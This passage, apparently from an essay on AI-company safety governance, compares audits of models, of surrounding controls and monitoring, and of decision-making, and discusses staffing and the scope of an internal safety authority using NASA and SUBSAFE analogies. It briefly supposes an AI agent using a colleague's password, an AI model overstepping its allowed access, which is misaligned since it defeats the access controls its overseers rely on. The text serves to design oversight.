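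Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model itself, of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and of how a company makes decisions. Audits of the model reveal its dangers most directly, but they go out of date fastest, need the scarcest experts and delay releases the most. Audits of decision-making take few resources and stay useful for longer. A company could therefore check once a year that nobody had bypassed the safety authority, and save its best testers for models that need a waiver.

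Good testers would still be hard to find. According to Schuett, few people understand both AI and internal audit, and the teams that build models lose every expert who joins the authority. NASA's trusted agents avoided this loss by staying on their projects, but then had little spare time when problems piled up. A company could move experts back and forth every year or two, which would spread their knowledge, but an expert who expects to rejoin a product team soon may not want to refuse its requests.

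The company would also have disputes over who decides. Leveson recommends explicit procedures for resolving conflicts between technical safety decisions and a program's cost and schedule. SUBSAFE avoids many such conflicts by covering only the submarine's watertightness and its ability to recover from flooding. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. An AI company would find it harder to define its safety authority's scope so clearly. The head of product might call the agent's use of a colleague's password an ordinary software bug, while the authority called it a safety failure. The company would have to decide in advance who settles that question, because if the head of product does, she can avoid the authority whenever she likes.
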